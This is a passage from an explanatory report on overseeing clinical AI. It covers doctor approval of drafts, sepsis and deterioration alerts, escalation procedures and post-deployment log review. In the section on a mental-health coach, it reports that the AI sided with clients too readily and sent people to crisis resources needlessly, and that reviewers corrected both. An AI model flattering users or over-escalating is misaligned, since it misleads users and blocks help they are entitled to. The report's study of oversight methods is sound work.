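An AI draft that a doctor must approve saves time only if reading, checking and correcting it take less time than doing the work without it. Clinics buy the tool to save this time, but the more thoroughly their doctors check the drafts, the less time it saves.

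This matters more when the original task was short. If the Korean and Japanese departments each added five minutes of checking against the patient's record, the Korean physicians would need about five and a half minutes for a note that they used to write in just over one. The Japanese therapists would need 15 minutes and would still save eight.

Portal messages are among the less favourable cases for this kind of approval. The knee-and-elbow draft was 103 words long, and the doctor who received it sent a 59-word reply. Typing 59 words takes about a minute and a half at 40 words a minute, while reading the draft takes about 26 seconds. The doctor has to read the patient's question and check the chart in either case, so the draft saves about a minute at most, minus any time spent editing. If a clinic reports that drafts save its doctors five minutes per message, it should find out which steps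 other than typing they are skipping.

Hospitals may use drafts to reduce burnout as well as to save time. Yesil (2026), in *AI Discharge Summaries Cut Physician Cognitive Fatigue*, reports that drafts saved barely three minutes per note but meaningfully reduced burnout. A hospital that wants less exhausted doctors could accept thorough checking even if the checking used up the time saved. It would still need to find out what causes the relief, since the doctors in the message simulation also reported less mental effort while missing most of the errors.

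A more common reply to the dilemma is that doctors need to check only the risky parts of an output. Nakano and Imura recommend this for their summaries. Suppose a summary has 60 statements and each takes 20 seconds to check, so a full check takes 20 minutes. If 15 of the statements concern drugs, allergies, diagnoses or follow-up, checking only those takes five minutes. If those 15 contain 80% of the serious errors, and the doctor catches half of the serious errors in the statements they check, the short check stops 40% of the serious errors. The full check stops 50%, but few hospitals would pay for the extra 15 minutes.

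However, the 80% is an assumption, and a hospital would have to measure the figure for its own tool. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, did this for 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, using the older models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Invented and inaccurate statements were most common in the plan for the patient's care, while omissions clustered in the history and the physical examination. A doctor who checked only the plan would have looked where inventions were most common but missed most of the omissions, which affected 47% of GPT-4's summaries. But only three errors scored 4 or more on a seven-point scale of potential harm, where 4 meant possible permanent harm. This supports selective checking if the hospital can predict where the rare dangerous errors will be.

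For some risky parts of the output, changing the design would help more than checking more closely. Highlighting a wrongly expanded abbreviation does not tell the doctor what the letters stood for, so it would be safer to stop the AI from expanding abbreviations at all. In Kyoto, the AI listed past illnesses from the record, and the therapist had to select the relevant ones for the summary, which is harder to do without reading than clicking "accept".

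Selective checking also means that a doctor's signature covers only the statements the doctor checked. If a doctor checks 15 of 60 statements, the other 45 enter the record without a human decision. The system should record which statements the doctor checked and mark the rest as unreviewed, so the next doctor does not mistake the signature for approval of the whole document.

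## Escalation to a person, and what happens when no one responds

Approval takes up a reviewer's time on every output, including the many that are correct. Escalation is meant to save that time by passing only some cases to a person, who can in principle review each more carefully.

Most of the evidence on escalation comes from alerts for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Software calculates a risk score in the background from every patient's record and alerts staff only when the score crosses a threshold. An important difference from a fully autonomous system is that nurses and doctors still look after patients who trigger no alert.

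### How a system selects cases for a person

| Trigger | Example | What it overlooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule | Call for help if a patient shows two of eight warning signs | Dangers that the rule's writers left out |
| Confidence threshold | Pass on any scan that the AI classifies with less than 95% confidence | Confident mistakes |
| Second model | Pass on any scan that two models classify differently | Mistakes that both models make |
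| The AI's own request | An agent stops and asks for a doctor when a patient's message doesn't fit its task | Problems that the agent doesn't recognise |

A 450-bed hospital in California had a fixed rule that staff must call the rapid response team, which comes to ward patients who are getting worse, whenever two or more of eight bedside signs were present. The team received about 88 calls per 1,000 admissions, according to *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need*.

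Anyone can check a fixed rule by hand, but it can be crude. NEWS2, the standard warning score for adult patients in NHS England, uses only vital signs. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* criticises it for ignoring age, frailty and laboratory results, and for producing many false positives. Machine-learning scores are not necessarily better. Edelson (2024) compared six warning scores across 362,926 hospital encounters. The machine-learning score eCARTv5 did best, but NEWS, which uses no AI, beat the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI), another machine-learning score.

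Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes a system of the last type in the table. Roy objects that existing arrangements rely on something outside the AI to bring in a human. The proposed AI would assess itself in four layers and call for a person when it found a problem. The first layer measures how uncertain the prediction is. The second checks whether the prediction makes sense in context and can be explained. The third monitors for ethical problems and for "proxy" failures, where the AI optimizes a stand-in for the real goal, such as predicting the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's need for it. The fourth enforces human command over the decision.

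For a sepsis score, the first layer might respond to a missing blood test, and the second to a racing heart in a patient who has just had surgery. Roy presents the architecture and its mathematics but has not yet tested it on clinical cases. Like the traffic light that Qazi and colleagues tested, the proposal uses AI to check AI, so the extra layers help only to the extent that they make errors on different cases from the prediction they check.

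### Errors that reach no one

The main weakness of escalation is that no one sees a case the system wrongly fails to escalate. When a doctor has to approve each draft, even a careless one at least opens it, but under escalation these errors go uncorrected however skilled the hospital's doctors are.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model missed two thirds of sepsis cases in its independent test. According to NHLBI, the US heart and lung research institute, it did so despite sending alerts for 18% of hospital stays. Even if staff had answered every alert instantly and correctly, the patients it missed would have been no better off.

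Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, and it performed better than the original at every site.

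The new model cannot reliably score patients in their first hour without a complete blood count, so the researchers excluded those who already met the criteria for sepsis by then and had no result. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total. Doctors probably recognise many of the excluded patients without the model, because these patients arrive visibly ill. An autonomous system would not have doctors as a backup, and its operator would have to look for missed cases by sampling those it had not escalated.

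### Where to set the threshold

An organisation can reduce missed escalations by escalating more cases, but only while its reviewers can keep up. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 20 wrong. One reviewer has 300 minutes a day and needs three minutes to check a case properly. In this example, the numbers are invented and the catch rate is assumed to fall when checks get shorter.

| Cases passed on | AI errors among them | Time for each case | Catch rate | Errors stopped |
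| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 8 | 7.5 minutes | 70% | 5.6 |
| 100 | 14 | 3 minutes | 70% | 9.8 |
| 250 | 17 | 72 seconds | 45% | 7.7 |
| 500 | 19 | 36 seconds | 25% | 4.8 |

At 40 cases the reviewer has time to spare, so a looser threshold helps. Beyond 100 cases, a looser threshold sends the reviewer a few more errors but leaves too little time to find them. The reviewer could instead spend three minutes on each of the 100 most suspicious cases and stop 9.8 errors however long the queue grew. The other 150 or 400 cases would then get no response, and somebody would have to decide in advance what happens to them.

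A hospital can also misjudge how long the checks will take. Escalation filters out the easy cases, so the ones reviewers receive are harder than average. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, who expected AI agents to take over routine administration but create new work in monitoring and handling exceptions. Although these are expectations rather than measurements, they are a reason to time reviewers on the kinds of cases that will be escalated to them.

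Thresholds do not transfer well between hospitals. Epic's newer sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia to catch 60% of the sepsis cases the model could score. Across the four health systems they studied, 13% to 26% of patients above the thresholds set this way had sepsis. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss far more cases than Emory does.

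The amount of overload also depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 14.5% of the patients whom the newer Epic model flagged at a threshold of 25 went on to develop sepsis. But the model keeps recalculating, and a patient who never develops sepsis can cross the threshold repeatedly, so only about 4% of the individual alerts were right. A hospital that relies on the per-patient figure to estimate its false alarms could therefore expect one alert in seven to be right when the actual rate is one in 25.

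Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond less often or more slowly when many alarms need no action. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023. The figure is second-hand, and some nurses may have gone to the patient without clicking on the alert, but such a system is hard to call a dependable safeguard.

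The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. If 30 patients are deteriorating and the ward can attend to only ten, a more accurate model won't solve the problem.

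A common remedy is to silence repeat alerts. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a system that updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes, pages staff if the risk exceeds a threshold, and then "snoozes" further alerts about that patient for six hours. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour snooze, the number of alerts fell substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false because silencing repeats doesn't make the first alert more accurate.

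### Four reasons for silence

A system that has passed a case to a person may hear nothing back. The remedy depends on where the response broke down.

| Failure | Example | Evidence in the record | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The message did not arrive | The nurse's pager has a flat battery | No delivery receipt | Try a second channel |
| It arrived, but nobody saw it | The nurse is resuscitating another patient | Delivery without acknowledgement | Contact somebody else |
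| Somebody saw it but did not act | The doctor takes it for another false alarm | Acknowledgement without an examination or order | Set a deadline for action; reduce false alarms |
| Somebody acted too late | The patient gets antibiotics after six hours | The times of the alert and the treatment | Shorten the deadlines; add staff |

Many hospitals cannot tell whether a recipient ignored a message or never received it. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* describes Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where hospital teams communicated largely through one-way text pages. When such a page goes unanswered, the sender cannot know which of the two happened.

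Researchers who don't measure how staff respond to alerts have trouble explaining their results. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a study of ward alerts in South Korea, found that sepsis patients' antibiotic treatment was stepped up 2.6 hours sooner after the system was introduced, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the researchers did not directly measure whether staff acknowledged or followed the alerts, the weak result could mean that the alerts were no use or that too few people read them.

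Better records exist for TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it produced 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of them within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. Nearly 3,500 alerts never got an evaluation. Some evaluations may have been late because a doctor reasonably treated a very sick patient before filling in the form.

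### A procedure for getting an answer

Hospitals already have procedures for critical test results, such as a potassium level high enough to stop the heart. The laboratory typically phones the clinician responsible, asks them to read the value back, and writes down their name and the time. If nobody answers, it phones someone else. Reading the value back shows that the right number reached a person, which a delivery receipt does not.

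An AI alert can follow much the same procedure. For suspected sepsis on a ward at night, it might work like this (the times are illustrative):

1. The alert goes to the nurse who is looking after the patient that night, by name, and not to a shared inbox. It gives the score, the readings behind it and any missing data.
2. The nurse has five minutes to acknowledge the alert and 15 minutes to examine the patient. A question about a routine prescription might allow two working days.
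3. Acknowledging the alert stops the five-minute clock but not the 15-minute one, so nobody can close the case with a click.
4. If the nurse does not acknowledge it in time, the alert goes to the nurse in charge, and then to the doctor on duty.
5. If nobody has examined the patient after 15 minutes, the rapid response team comes without waiting for anyone's permission.
6. The system records each message, acknowledgement, examination and treatment with its time.

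Someone has to keep the list of who receives alerts up to date, or an alert will go to a nurse who is on holiday. Gaube and colleagues stress that human oversight does not arise incidentally and must be explicitly assigned. They add that a person can safely take over from an AI only if they are sufficiently aware of the situation. The first message therefore has to contain more than a score.

Hospitals differ in how many people an alert passes through. *Impact of a Rapid Response Team in Oncological Settings and Associated Outcomes* describes a cancer hospital in Lahore where staff first told the patient's treating team, then called the rapid response team if the patient needed more help. RWJBarnabas Health, a group of hospitals in New Jersey, instead sends AI alerts for its highest-risk patients straight to rapid response teams. The direct route saves minutes when a patient is deteriorating,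 but false alarms take up intensive-care specialists' time.

Adding people to the escalation list helps less than it seems to. If three people are alerted in turn, and each has an independent 80% chance of responding within five minutes, someone will respond 99.2% of the time, though it may take up to 15 minutes. But their chances are often not independent, because a network failure cuts off all three, and on a bad night all three may be with the same patient. The final step should therefore use a different communication channel and staff from outside the ward.

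Silencing repeat alerts can also undo the procedure. In the Duke system as DIHI describes it, the six-hour snooze follows the notification, whether or not anyone has read it. If that page is missed, the system sends no further alert during the snooze, even if the patient gets worse. The eight-hour snooze that Wong and colleagues simulated would have the same problem. At three of their four sites, more than half of the patients whom the model caught met the criteria for sepsis within eight hours of first crossing the threshold. At Emory the median time was 1.9 hours. It would be safer to start the snooze only when somebody accepts the case.

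### When the safe default is to continue

However good the procedure, some cases will reach the end of it with no answer. The right safe default then depends on the task.

| Unanswered case | Possible default | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renewal of a cholesterol drug; the patient has two weeks' tablets left | Hold the renewal and ask again the next day | A short wait costs little |
| Renewal of an epilepsy drug; the patient takes the last tablet today | Provide a few days' supply at the usual dose, if the law allows, and call the on-duty pharmacist | Stopping suddenly can cause seizures |
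| Suspected sepsis on a ward | Send the rapid response team | Delay can be fatal, and an unnecessary visit does little harm |
| A patient tells a chatbot about crushing chest pain | Tell the patient at once to call an ambulance | No reviewer is likely to be fast enough |

Designers of software often treat stopping as the safe choice, but a patient can come to harm because a medicine stops. Let *p* be the probability that a medicine is wrong for the patient, *C* the harm of continuing it if it is wrong, and *S* the harm of stopping it if it is right. Continuing does less expected harm when

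*p* × *C* < (1 − *p*) × *S*.

Suppose continuing a wrong medicine does 10 units of harm (*C*) and stopping a right one does 1 (*S*). If there is a 5% chance that the medicine is wrong, continuing does 0.5 units of harm on average and stopping does 0.95, so the system should continue. But if the system escalated the case because a new blood test showed possible kidney damage from the drug, the chance might be 40%. Continuing would then do 4 units of harm on average and stopping only 0.6. The right default for the same prescription can therefore be to continue or to stop, depending on why the system escalated the case.

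Both harms also grow with time. This favors a few days' supply, which avoids a sudden stop and limits how long a mistake can last.

When no one responds to an alert, the default action should do no more than the situation requires. For suspected sepsis, it makes sense to send people to the patient, but not to start antibiotics automatically, because most alerts are false. At Michigan, 87% of the patients above the threshold did not have sepsis. Sending people also adds work. If a hospital gets 100 alerts a day and staff leave 20 unanswered, its rapid response team will have 20 extra visits to make.

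### The chain from error to correction

Escalation prevents harm only if the system passes on the error, somebody responds in time, and that person recognises the error and corrects it. The share of errors prevented is

*s* × *r* × *d*,

where *s* is the share of errors that the system escalates, *r* the share of those that get a timely response, and *d* the catch rate among the cases that do. If *s* is 0.8, *r* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.7, the result is 0.504, so about half of the errors get through.

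The formula helps show which improvement would do the most good. In this example, a perfect response rate would raise the result only from 50% to 56%, while perfect escalation would raise it to 63% and perfect reviewers to 72%. These gains are rarely independent, though. If a hospital loosens the threshold until *s* reaches 0.95, and the extra cases reduce *r* to 0.7 and *d* to 0.6, the result drops to 40%.

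TREWS identified 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians evaluated 73% of its alerts within three hours. Roughly 60% of cases would therefore be both identified and evaluated within three hours, and 43% within one hour. If clinicians then made the right decision 70% of the time (an assumption, since nobody reported this number), 42% of cases would be identified, evaluated within three hours and handled correctly, or 30% with a one-hour deadline. The real figures may be higher, because staff probably respond faster to patients who look ill than to false alarms.

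To be useful, an alert also has to arrive before staff suspect the problem themselves. Wong and colleagues took the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In the cases the newer Epic model caught, its median lead over that first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Emory staff who took three hours to respond to an alert would have lost that lead in a typical case.

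### Whether the alerts save lives

The best-known evidence that a prompt response matters comes from a 2022 study of TREWS by Adams and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The study analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

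This does not prove that the quick response saved them, because nobody assigned patients to a fast or a slow response. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when the case is typical and easy to treat, and slowly when the patient has several illnesses that make the case harder to interpret. A slow response may also indicate an overstretched ward, where all care is worse. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the data.

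Randomised trials avoid this problem, and their results vary. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sites switched on a visible alert for septic shock in random order. In one condition, 39.0% of patients received the early treatment, compared with 38.9% in the other. The alert made no material difference to shock or time to antibiotics.

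Another trial, with 598 emergency patients, combined a sepsis flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, up from 22.5. In a Thai hospital, a real-time alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Staff there were already fast, with a median time of 50 minutes before the alert, which fell only to 46.

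The evidence suggests but does not establish that alerts work when a particular person has a job to do in response. The pharmacist trial is consistent with this, as is Telesepsis, a programme in five US emergency departments that combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations. Nguyen and colleagues compared results before and after the programme began, and found that compliance with a standard set of sepsis treatments rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. A before-and-after comparison is limited evidence, however, and the trials differed in their patients and models as well as in who received the alert.

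Stronger evidence for an organised response comes from an alert for general deterioration. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), Gallo and colleagues studied a hospital where a high EDI score prompted a nurse and a physician to meet about the patient. They compared patients just above the alert threshold, whose scores prompted a meeting, with similar patients just below it. At the threshold, the meeting reduced the need for a higher level of care by 10.4 percentage points. The method provides little evidence about patients far above the threshold, who may be too ill for a meeting to change much.

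The RWJBarnabas study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, is much larger. It covered 23,132 high-risk patients (those with an EDI score above 60) at 11 hospitals (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that after introducing the alerts, the hospitals activated rapid response teams in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%. Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

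This was also a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in care may have contributed. The odds of death fell by about 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. The researchers credit staff education and greater awareness as well as the alerts. Even with automatic notification, more than six in ten high-risk stays had no rapid response activation. In some of these, the patient's own doctors may have been handling the problem, while in others the alert may have gone unanswered.

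Hospitals seem to have got good results with the EDI by organising people around it, even though Edelson found it less accurate than NEWS. If so, a hospital with a limited budget might gain more from a reliable response than from a better model, at least until missed escalations become the main problem. A trial could test this by giving every ward the same score and threshold, then randomly assigning some wards only an on-screen message and others also a named responder, a deadline and a rapid response team that comes if nobody answers.

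## Reviewing logs after the fact

When an AI system selects which cases to escalate, a hospital can find the cases it should have escalated but didn't only by reviewing its logs. This review doesn't delay anyone's care, and the hospital can choose how many cases to read. But by the time someone reads a record, the AI's decision has already been applied to the patient.

### What pooled records reveal

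The heart-sound experiment showed how poorly clinicians notice a failing tool when working through cases one at a time. Pooled records make such failures easier to see. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) introduces MedLog, a protocol that creates a record each time an AI model interacts with a person, another algorithm or an automated workflow. The researchers applied it to four deployments in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. In one, the records showed that a model predicting whether patients would attend their appointments did worse during severe weather. In another, laboratory testing increased after AI alerts that intensive-care patients were deteriorating.

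Pooling can also hide a failure if reviewers look only at the average. Suppose a tool gets 5% of cases wrong in every patient group, and an update raises its error rate to 15% in a group that accounts for a tenth of cases. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 6%. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends monitoring performance by demographic, clinical and technical subgroup, because a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or on one generation of equipment.

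Breaking the results down by group helps only if the log records the right outcome. One case examined in *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) is a cost-based risk algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients. A score that predicts spending will be low for people on whom the health system spends little, however ill they are. If reviewers compared predicted with actual spending, such an algorithm could look accurate for every group. They would have to compare its scores with a measure of illness to see the problem.

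### What a usable log holds

For an AI-drafted discharge summary, a reviewer would need at least seven entries.

| Entry | In this case | What the reviewer can't tell without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The notes and drug chart that the AI used | Whether the AI misread the record or the record was wrong |
| Output | The unedited draft | Which words were the AI's and which the doctor's |
| Model version | The version and settings in use that day | Whether the errors began with an update |
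| What the doctor saw | The screen, including any warnings | Whether the doctor had a fair chance of noticing the error |
| Decision | Accepted, edited or rejected, and why | Whether the doctor caught the error |
| Time taken | From opening the draft to signing it | Whether the doctor could have read it |
| Outcome | A corrected dose, a readmission, a complaint | Whether the error did any harm |

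MedLog's nine fields (header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback) cover most of the table, but a hospital using the protocol to oversee its reviewers should make sure that one field stores what was on the screen and how long the check took. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on software for grading prostate biopsies, focuses more on the human's part. It recommends recording the AI's output, the pathologist's final diagnosis, whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's, and why. It also recommends recording the scanner and staining conditions, so that reviewers can tell whether errors cluster on slides from one machine.

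The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*. A hospital that relies on the vendor's log may still not know when the vendor changed the model. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises institutions to keep their own record of the deployed version.

The outcome is usually the hardest log entry to fill in. A cancer that the AI missed may be diagnosed two years later at another hospital, and until then the log shows an uneventful case. Reviewers who want an answer sooner have to ask an expert to judge the AI's output.

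*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* describes the aim of logging as "reconstructability, not indiscriminate defensive documentation", so that someone who was not there can work out what happened. MedLog saves space by sampling events according to risk and limiting how long it keeps them. But a hospital that keeps few records of cases classed as low-risk will struggle to find out whether they really were.

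### How many errors pass before the first detection

Few hospitals can review every record, so the number of errors that slip by depends on the size of the sample. Let *p* be the share of cases that the hospital reviews, chosen at random, and *d* the catch rate among them. The hospital detects any given error only if the case is in the sample and the reviewer recognises the mistake, which has a probability of *pd*. The chance that the first detection comes at the *k*th error is

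(1 − *pd*)^(*k* − 1) × *pd*,

and the average value of *k* is 1/(*pd*). With a 5% sample and a catch rate of 80%, *pd* is 0.04, so the first detection comes on average at the 25th error.

The number of errors that occur before the hospital detects one can differ widely from the average. The hospital has a 36% chance of detecting none of the first 25 errors, and its chance of detecting at least one doesn't reach 95% until 74 have occurred.

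| Share reviewed | Catch rate | Average number of errors up to the first detection | Errors needed for a 95% chance of a detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 80% | 125 | 373 |
| 5% | 80% | 25 | 74 |
| 5% | 40% | 50 | 149 |
| 10% | 40% | 25 | 74 |
| 20% | 80% | about 6 | 18 |

A hospital that doubles its sample catches no more errors if the extra work halves the catch rate, as the second and fourth rows show. One detected error is rarely enough to reveal a pattern. If reviewers need to see three similar mistakes before they suspect a fault, the system will make 75 such errors on average before they do, with the 5% sample and 80% catch rate.

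### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen records and find no errors. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of drawing *n* error-free cases is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean records, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 errors a month in a system that handles 10,000 cases a month.

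The rule assumes that the reviewers would have recognised any error they saw. If they catch only a fraction *d* of errors, the limit rises to 3/(*nd*), which is 1.25% in this example when *d* is 80%.

Small groups of patients need samples of their own. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of them, and 15 clean records are compatible with an error rate of up to 18% in that group. To bring that limit down to 1%, the hospital needs about 300 clean records from the group. Sampling the group separately takes far less work than drawing the 6,000 records from all patients that would be needed to include that many.

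### Random, risk-weighted and complaint-led review

| How the hospital picks cases | Good for | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | Estimating the error rate; finding faults nobody expected | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
| Weighted by risk | Finding many errors per hour of review | Errors that the risk rating does not recognise |
| After a complaint | Problems that patients and staff notice | Errors that nobody notices; people who do not complain |

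Suppose screening software flags 1,000 of 10,000 cases as risky. The AI was wrong in 8% of the flagged cases and 2% of the others, and clinicians have time to review 500. A random sample of 500 would contain about 13 errors, while 500 flagged cases would contain about 40. But reviewing only flagged cases would miss every error in the unflagged cases, which contain 180 of the 260 total.

A hospital could review 400 flagged cases and 100 drawn at random from the rest. It would expect to find 34 errors, six fewer than if it reviewed only flagged cases, but it would also get some evidence about the unflagged ones. That evidence would be limited. Even if all 100 records were clean, the error rate could still be 3%, or 270 errors among the 9,000 unflagged cases. The hospital would also need to weight its results, because flagged cases are overrepresented in the sample. The error rate is 6.8% in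 the 500 reviewed cases but 2.6% across all cases.

Complaints take little effort to collect and can reveal problems that no one thought to look for. *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control* recommends giving clinicians a visible way to flag outputs and giving each tool a named owner who will follow up. Complaints are a poor way to find a missed diagnosis, though, because neither the patient nor the doctor knows that anything is wrong. They may also under-represent patients who don't speak the local language or don't expect anyone to listen.

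### 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, uses a mixture of these methods to oversee an AI coach for clients between therapy sessions. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe its use in 352,649 conversations over ten months. They argue that having a clinician review every reply would be impractical and possibly less safe, citing research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes.

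Before the coach's release, the company's clinicians set limits on what it may do. It may help a client practise a coping skill, for instance, but not diagnose or adjust treatment. During a conversation, a second language model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If it finds a serious concern, the system pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist.

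Log review comes afterwards:

1. Another language model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness.
2. Psychologists and clinical social workers review a selection. They give priority to safety events and sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily.
3. They also review a random sample of unflagged conversations, as a baseline.
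4. Clinicians and engineers use the findings to change the coach, the danger checks and the scoring.

Reviewers confirmed lower quality in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones, so the automated scores are somewhat informative. However, the paper doesn't report the percentage agreement between clinicians and the model or how many conversations clinicians reviewed. It reports that flagging captured "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but that proportion depends on how many conversations the model flagged. With a fourfold difference, flagging 10% of conversations would capture about 31% of the poor ones, and flagging 40% would capture about 73%.

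The review led to at least two changes. Clinicians noticed that the system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and the company adjusted the thresholds. They also found that the coach's responses favored the client too readily in personal conflicts, partly because it retained so much of the conversation that its responses gradually came to reflect the client's view. The company therefore shortened the coach's memory.

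Scult and colleagues report that later evaluations confirmed both improvements, but they give no figures. They also report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations and showed more motivation in 64.9%. These percentages come from automated scoring with no comparison group, and a coach that simply agreed with its clients might raise them too.

Three of the five authors are employees of the company, one is an adviser, and the fifth works with it on research, so the paper is best read as a developer's account of a workable procedure. An outside team would need to review a random sample of conversations, without seeing the automated scores, to establish how many harmful ones the procedure misses.

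### Telling drift from other changes

A model can get worse without anyone altering it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems and disease prevalence among the causes. To detect such drift, a hospital can set an upper limit on the errors it expects in each month's sample and investigate when the count exceeds it.

Suppose a tool's normal error rate is 2%, and reviewers recognise every error in a random sample of 500 cases a month. They would expect ten errors a month, with a standard deviation of about three. If the hospital investigates when the count is at least three standard deviations above the average, the threshold is 20 errors. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the count will reach 20 in about half of months, so the hospital should notice within about two months. With only 100 cases a month, the equivalent threshold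 is seven errors, which a doubled error rate would reach in only about one month in nine.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes how the performance of an AI for diagnosing COVID-19 varied over 19 weeks. Its average AUC was about 0.70, meaning that it scored a patient with the disease higher than one without it about 70% of the time. In different quarters of that period, the AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. A hospital that tested the tool only in its best weeks would have expected too much of it, though some of the variation may be chance.

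A successful tool can also appear to be failing. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, explain that if an alert leads staff to prevent the event it predicted, the prediction will look wrong. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without help, and prompt treatment prevents this in 20 of them. The log will show 20 correct alerts instead of 40. An analyst who doesn't know about the treatment might conclude that the model's precision has halved, and switch it off.

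The log should therefore record what staff did after each alert. Even then, a simple before-and-after count cannot separate the effect of treatment from a change in the model. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomising where possible and otherwise using methods such as introducing the tool in stages or comparing patients just above and below the alert threshold, as Gallo and colleagues did.

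Disagreements between the AI and its reviewers are also ambiguous. In a study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures from records, cited by Poursoltan and colleagues, human abstractors were wrong in nearly half of the discrepancies. A hospital that counted every discrepancy as an AI error would have overestimated the AI's error rate almost twofold. Hospitals need another expert to decide who was right.

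### Whether hospitals keep watching

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinician oversight after launch. The article does not name the review or its authors, so it is hard to check how they chose the studies or what they counted as formal.

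Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes too far. A hospital may have a monitoring committee that never appears in a paper about the model's accuracy, and many researchers write up a project before its long-term maintenance has begun. Even if the 12 deployments were a random sample and their papers mentioned everything, finding such oversight in none of them would be compatible with up to 22% of all deployments having it.

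*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an agent built into a hospital's electronic records, with live clinician feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking in a single continuous system. The researchers knew of no earlier demonstration of that combination, which supports Yesil's broader point that published examples are rare.

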